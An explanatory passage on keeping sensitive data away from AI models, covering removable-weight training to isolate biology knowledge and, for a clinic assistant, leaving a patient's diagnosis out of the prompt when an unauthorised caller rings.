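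On models trained on Wikipedia, this gave a better balance than filtering between removing biology and keeping other knowledge. It was also less affected by labelling errors, because unlabelled biology articles still mostly updated the designated weights. A developer could keep the removable part for authorised users and delete it for everyone else. But the models were small and biology is a broad subject, so these results are weak evidence about whether the method could isolate one attribute of one person.

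The simplest way to protect an in-context secret is to leave it out of the prompt. The clinic's software could check who is calling and include Anna's diagnosis only if the caller is entitled to it. When her brother calls, the diagnosis isn't in the prompt, so even someone reading every activation could learn only what the rest of the prompt and the model's weights imply, which an instruction to withhold the diagnosis can't guarantee.

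The software would also have to leave out the metformin and avoid notes such as "diagnosis withheld" that appear only for patients who have a diagnosis. The check has to happen outside the model, before the software builds the prompt. If Anna called first and then handed the phone to her brother, the software would need to start a new conversation, because otherwise the assistant could attend to her record.

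The assistant also could no longer use the diagnosis to work out, for example, that Anna needs a double-length appointment. A separate program could read her record and pass on only the appointment length, so the assistant would learn much less.
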